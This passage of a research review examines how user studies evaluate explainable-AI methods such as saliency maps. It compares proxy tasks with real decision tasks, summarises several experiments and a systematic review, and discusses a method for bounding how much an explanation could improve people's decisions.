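Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of task directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They simulated an AI that judged from photos of meals whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. Instead of saliency maps, the explanations were either four photos of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

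Both experiments used the same 24 photos and recruited people from Mechanical Turk. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for half of the photos and the other kind for the rest.

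| | Similar photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the photos in the proxy task and the ingredient lists in the decision task, and their trust ratings reversed in the same way. Nothing in the proxy task's results suggested that the photos would help people overrule the AI when it was wrong. Even within the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists, which left them more likely than the photos did to repeat the AI's mistakes.

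Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. The proxy task forces people to study the explanation, and they like the one that is easier to understand. In the decision task they can skip it, and they may accept the AI's recommendation rather than work through a list of ingredients. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photos, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them look at the explanations more closely, though a result from so few people is weak evidence.

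The reversal in preference is convincing. The two shares differ by 25 percentage points, more than three standard errors, and Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task, so on that measure the proxy task's result matched the decision task's. The results differed between tasks only when the AI was wrong, and by a rough calculation that difference is a little over two standard errors. The explanations also differed slightly, because those in the decision task stated the AI's recommendation, which had to be hidden in the proxy task.

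Simple rules would have done as well as the participants or better. In the proxy task, participants scored 64%, but they would have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. In the decision task, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The explanations helped (p = 0.02), but people could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

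If people make little use of saliency maps because studying them takes effort, tests of the maps for agents may overestimate how much people would use them in practice. In the 2021 Ms. Pac-Man study, participants seldom mentioned the maps even though every question was about the agents. Someone busy with their own decision would have even less reason to study them.

### When the AI is the subject of the work

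Müller defends proxy tasks because some people's job is to understand the AI. These tasks can be highly informative about whether maps are useful to AI developers or to people who evaluate the safety of computer vision systems. The students who discovered that an agent was reading hint pixels were doing similar work on a small scale.

The defence suits some tasks better than others. Developers look for flaws as part of their job, but they don't have to match maps to clips, and they can run the program to see the agent's next move. The participants also have to resemble the people who do the work. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review of saliency maps used laypeople, and only 6% used AI experts.

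Gyevnar and Towers therefore want researchers to choose a measure to suit the explanation's purpose and audience. They distinguish debugging, which includes checking an agent before release and investigating it after a fault, from teaming, in which people and agents work together.

| Purpose | Measure | What it records | A drawback they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| debugging | next action | whether people predict the agent's next move or moves | hard to set up when there are very many possible actions |
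| debugging | goal | whether people pick the agent's goal from a list | requires training several agents |
| debugging | sub-goal | whether people know what the agent is trying to do over its next few moves | no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| debugging | counterfactual | whether people know what change to the scene would alter the agent's action | the smallest such change takes a lot of computing to find |
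| teaming | task completion | how well people and agents do a job | people may succeed without the explanation |
| teaming | conflict | how often team members get in each other's way | difficult to measure |

Researchers can also record the time people take in either setting, although it is a very noisy measure.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest making next-action prediction harder by asking participants to predict several moves in a row, or the move the agent considers worst. But they warn that the task may have little practical use, because a developer would have to go through hundreds of explanations to follow an agent to its goal and might still not see the larger plan.

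The choice of measure can determine which explanation looks best. A sentence naming the agent's next move would let people score perfectly in a prediction task, if the rules allowed it, but such sentences barely helped people in the 2025 goal test. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as the "no explanation" baseline. The saliency maps in the goal test did no better than that baseline.

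Sorting measures by purpose does not show that they predict success at that purpose. Real developers rarely have a list of four goals that includes the right one. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same explanations, then ask one group to identify the agent's goal and the other to find and fix a fault. If the explanations ranked in the same order for both groups, the goal test would be a reasonable substitute for the slower and more expensive fault-fixing test.

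### Sixty-eight studies of images

The literature on image classifiers is much larger than the one on agents, so it offers a check on the results for agents. Müller searched it in February 2024 and found 68 suitable studies in 52 publications, with pictures ranging from everyday objects to X-rays. Each study had to use real saliency maps and measure what people did, not only what they thought of the maps. Müller excluded videos and interactive games, so the chess puzzles from 2019 are the only game material in the review.

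Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found that the maps made people do worse. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had mixed results. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they don't reflect how large or consistent the effects were. A study that tests many conditions also has more chances to find a benefit in one of them.

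The type of task explains more. In 37 studies the task was about the AI, in 27 it was about the image, and four had both. Maps rarely helped when people had to classify the image themselves, whether it showed everyday objects, similar bird species, medical scans or mines on sonar. Most of the apparent successes came from comparing people who had maps with random guessing. Maps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart, and one kind of map helped chess players find good moves.

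Maps were more useful in tasks about the AI, especially for finding a bug or bias. Developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model was using. However, some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples, and it was not always clear what to do about it.

The results for predicting the AI's answer are much less encouraging. No study in the review found a consistent benefit, and whether maps helped depended largely on what people had to understand to make the prediction. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias, and when people had to learn how it told apart two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people see why it confused two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps for right and wrong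 answers looked almost the same.

Whether maps helped more when the AI was right or wrong also depended on the task. In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, because they could show that it was relying on something irrelevant. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right, because a map of a wrong answer draws people's attention to the wrong place.

Müller concludes that a map is useful when knowing *where* the AI is looking is enough to solve the task. The experiments on agents fit this rule well, although Müller's review covers almost none of them. Maps helped students find the hint pixels, which were in one place on the screen, but did not help people name an agent's goal.

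The rule still needs a direct test. Müller inferred what each task required from the published descriptions after the results were known, and says this involved interpretation. The review also set no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. An experiment could test the rule by showing participants the same agent and maps and asking two questions, one about a place on the screen and one about a plan.

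### Predicting what a classifier will miss

The closest parallel to the Pac-Man prediction task is an online experiment by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photos. For each photo, participants first studied 12 similar examples and saw whether the classifier had been right about them. Half the participants also saw an LRP saliency map next to each example. Independently of this, half saw the classifier's scores for its ten highest-rated labels.

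The new photo had no map, so this test avoids the main flaw of the Pac-Man task, in which the map for the move in question could hint at the answer. A map of an example could help only if it taught people something that also applied to the new photo.

People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The difference of 5.6 points is less than one photo in 14, and its 95% confidence interval extends from nearly zero to 11 points. The scores had no significant effect. The result is compatible with the Pac-Man study, where the measured gain was 1.5 points but a gain of up to 9 was also consistent with the data.

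The published figures also show where the gain came from. Alqaraawi and colleagues give one set of accuracies for the classifier's errors in their results and a different set in their conclusion. The two sets fit together exactly if the second describes only the 32 people who saw maps. The figures for the other 32 then follow by subtraction:

| What the classifier did | Photos | With maps | Without maps |
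|---|---|---|---|
| recognised the animal | 6 | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| missed the animal | 4 | 43.8% | 29.7% |
| reported an animal that was not there | 4 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| all | 14 | 60.7% | 55.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from photos that the classifier got wrong, mainly those in which it missed the animal. This agrees with Müller's finding about tasks that focus on the AI. People with maps seem to have distinguished the classifier's failures from its successes rather than simply trusting it less, because they predicted its successes just as well as people without maps. For the ten photos that contained the animal, with "will recognise it" as the signal, d′ is about 0.67 with maps and 0.28 without. Only four photos showed a missed animal, so the pattern may not hold for other photos.

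Even with maps, people were wrong about most of the classifier's errors. They expected it to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photos. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, and the set contained no photos in which the classifier correctly reported that the animal was absent. As a result, someone who answered "it will recognise it" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this, but it shows how much scores in such a test depend on the choice of photos.

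The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the classifier used, 84% of those named by the map group were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the other group. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map cannot show the influence of contrast or lighting, which are properties of the whole image. A map also does not show how much the classifier's score would fall if the ears were hidden. Noticing the right features may therefore not be enough to predict the classifier's answer.

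### Studies since the review

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned about a classifier from five examples and then predicted its answers for seven new photos. One classifier was biased in how it told huskies from wolves. Participants who trained with maps of what stands out to the eye, which contain no information about the classifier, predicted its answers less accurately than people who had no explanation. The design and result match those of Colin and colleagues, so this is probably the same evidence in a later publication.

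In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that explained its predictions through understandable concepts, which the experts could correct. They were right 81.7% of the time when they also had saliency maps and 75% when they did not. This gain is larger than the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found, and it is in people's accuracy at the task itself. But the sample was small, and the p-value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which only checks whether maps help. A two-tailed test would give about 0.18.

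Two studies from 2026 show that researchers still rely on proxy tasks and ratings. *Disentangling Hallucinations* had 200 people look at heatmaps of photos with at least two objects and say which object the model was focusing on. The 2016 Grad-CAM study used nearly the same question. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the model's classification. Neither measure shows whether people would make better decisions or find more faults.

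### How much could an explanation improve a decision?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on decisions made with AI assistance and found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. A result like this could mean that the explanations were poor, that people used them badly, or that there was little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), who cite the meta-analysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the room for improvement before testing anyone.

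Their method requires a decision with a set of possible actions *a*, an unknown fact *s* about the world, and a score u(a,s) for taking each action when each fact is true. It then compares two ideal decision-makers who know all the relevant probabilities. One never looks at the case in hand and always takes the action that is best on average. The other sees the available information x and takes the best action for each case:

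R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a,s)]

R_X = E[maxₐ E[u(a,s) | x]]

E stands for the average over cases. The difference R_X − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain from the information.

Suppose a supervisor watches a Ms. Pac-Man agent and must decide on each screen whether to take over because the agent is about to lose a life. In this invented example, the agent is in danger on 20% of screens, so a supervisor who never takes over is right 80% of the time. If perfect use of the screen would raise that to 95%, the possible gain is 15 percentage points. If people are already right 85% of the time without saliency maps, the maps can add at most 10 points. A test with people then measures how many of those 10 points the maps add. A gain of two points would be a fifth of what was possible, but it would be hard to judge from the two-point figure alone whether to look for better maps.

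The explanation is calculated from the input and the AI's prediction, so it adds no information to them and the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from it. Guo and colleagues can therefore work out whether a decision is worth studying before they choose an explanation. People may still benefit from a saliency map, because it can make the same information easier to use.

The method was applied to two earlier studies in which an AI helped people judge texts, mostly with highlighted words. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the 3-point advantage of the real highlights could be due to chance.

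Random highlights contain no information about the review, so they probably improved decisions by making people trust the AI more. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention that the original study found this increase in trust. Berger and colleagues calculated that in a fake-review task, following the AI more often can raise accuracy even if people become no better at judging its advice. People may therefore decide better without having understood the explanation, and a good score in a proxy task doesn't prove that they would decide better.

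In the other study, people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and two studies are too few to show how reliable such predictions are.

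The calculation is harder for images than for short lists of facts. Almost every screen in a data set is unique, so the ideal decision-maker could memorise the right answer for each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but their estimate depends on how the cases are grouped. The upper limit is also not guaranteed if participants see the full images, which may contain useful details that the grouping removed.

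Debugging needs a different calculation because the unknown fact is about the AI itself. In the 2025 goal test, for example, the upper limit is the accuracy of an ideal reader who knows how each agent's maps tend to look. The map-sorting program suggested in the previous section would estimate this limit. If the program scored only 30%, when guessing would score 25%, there would be little point in teaching people to read these maps more carefully. A score of 90% would show that the maps contain enough information to answer correctly most of the time, and training or a clearer display might help people use it.
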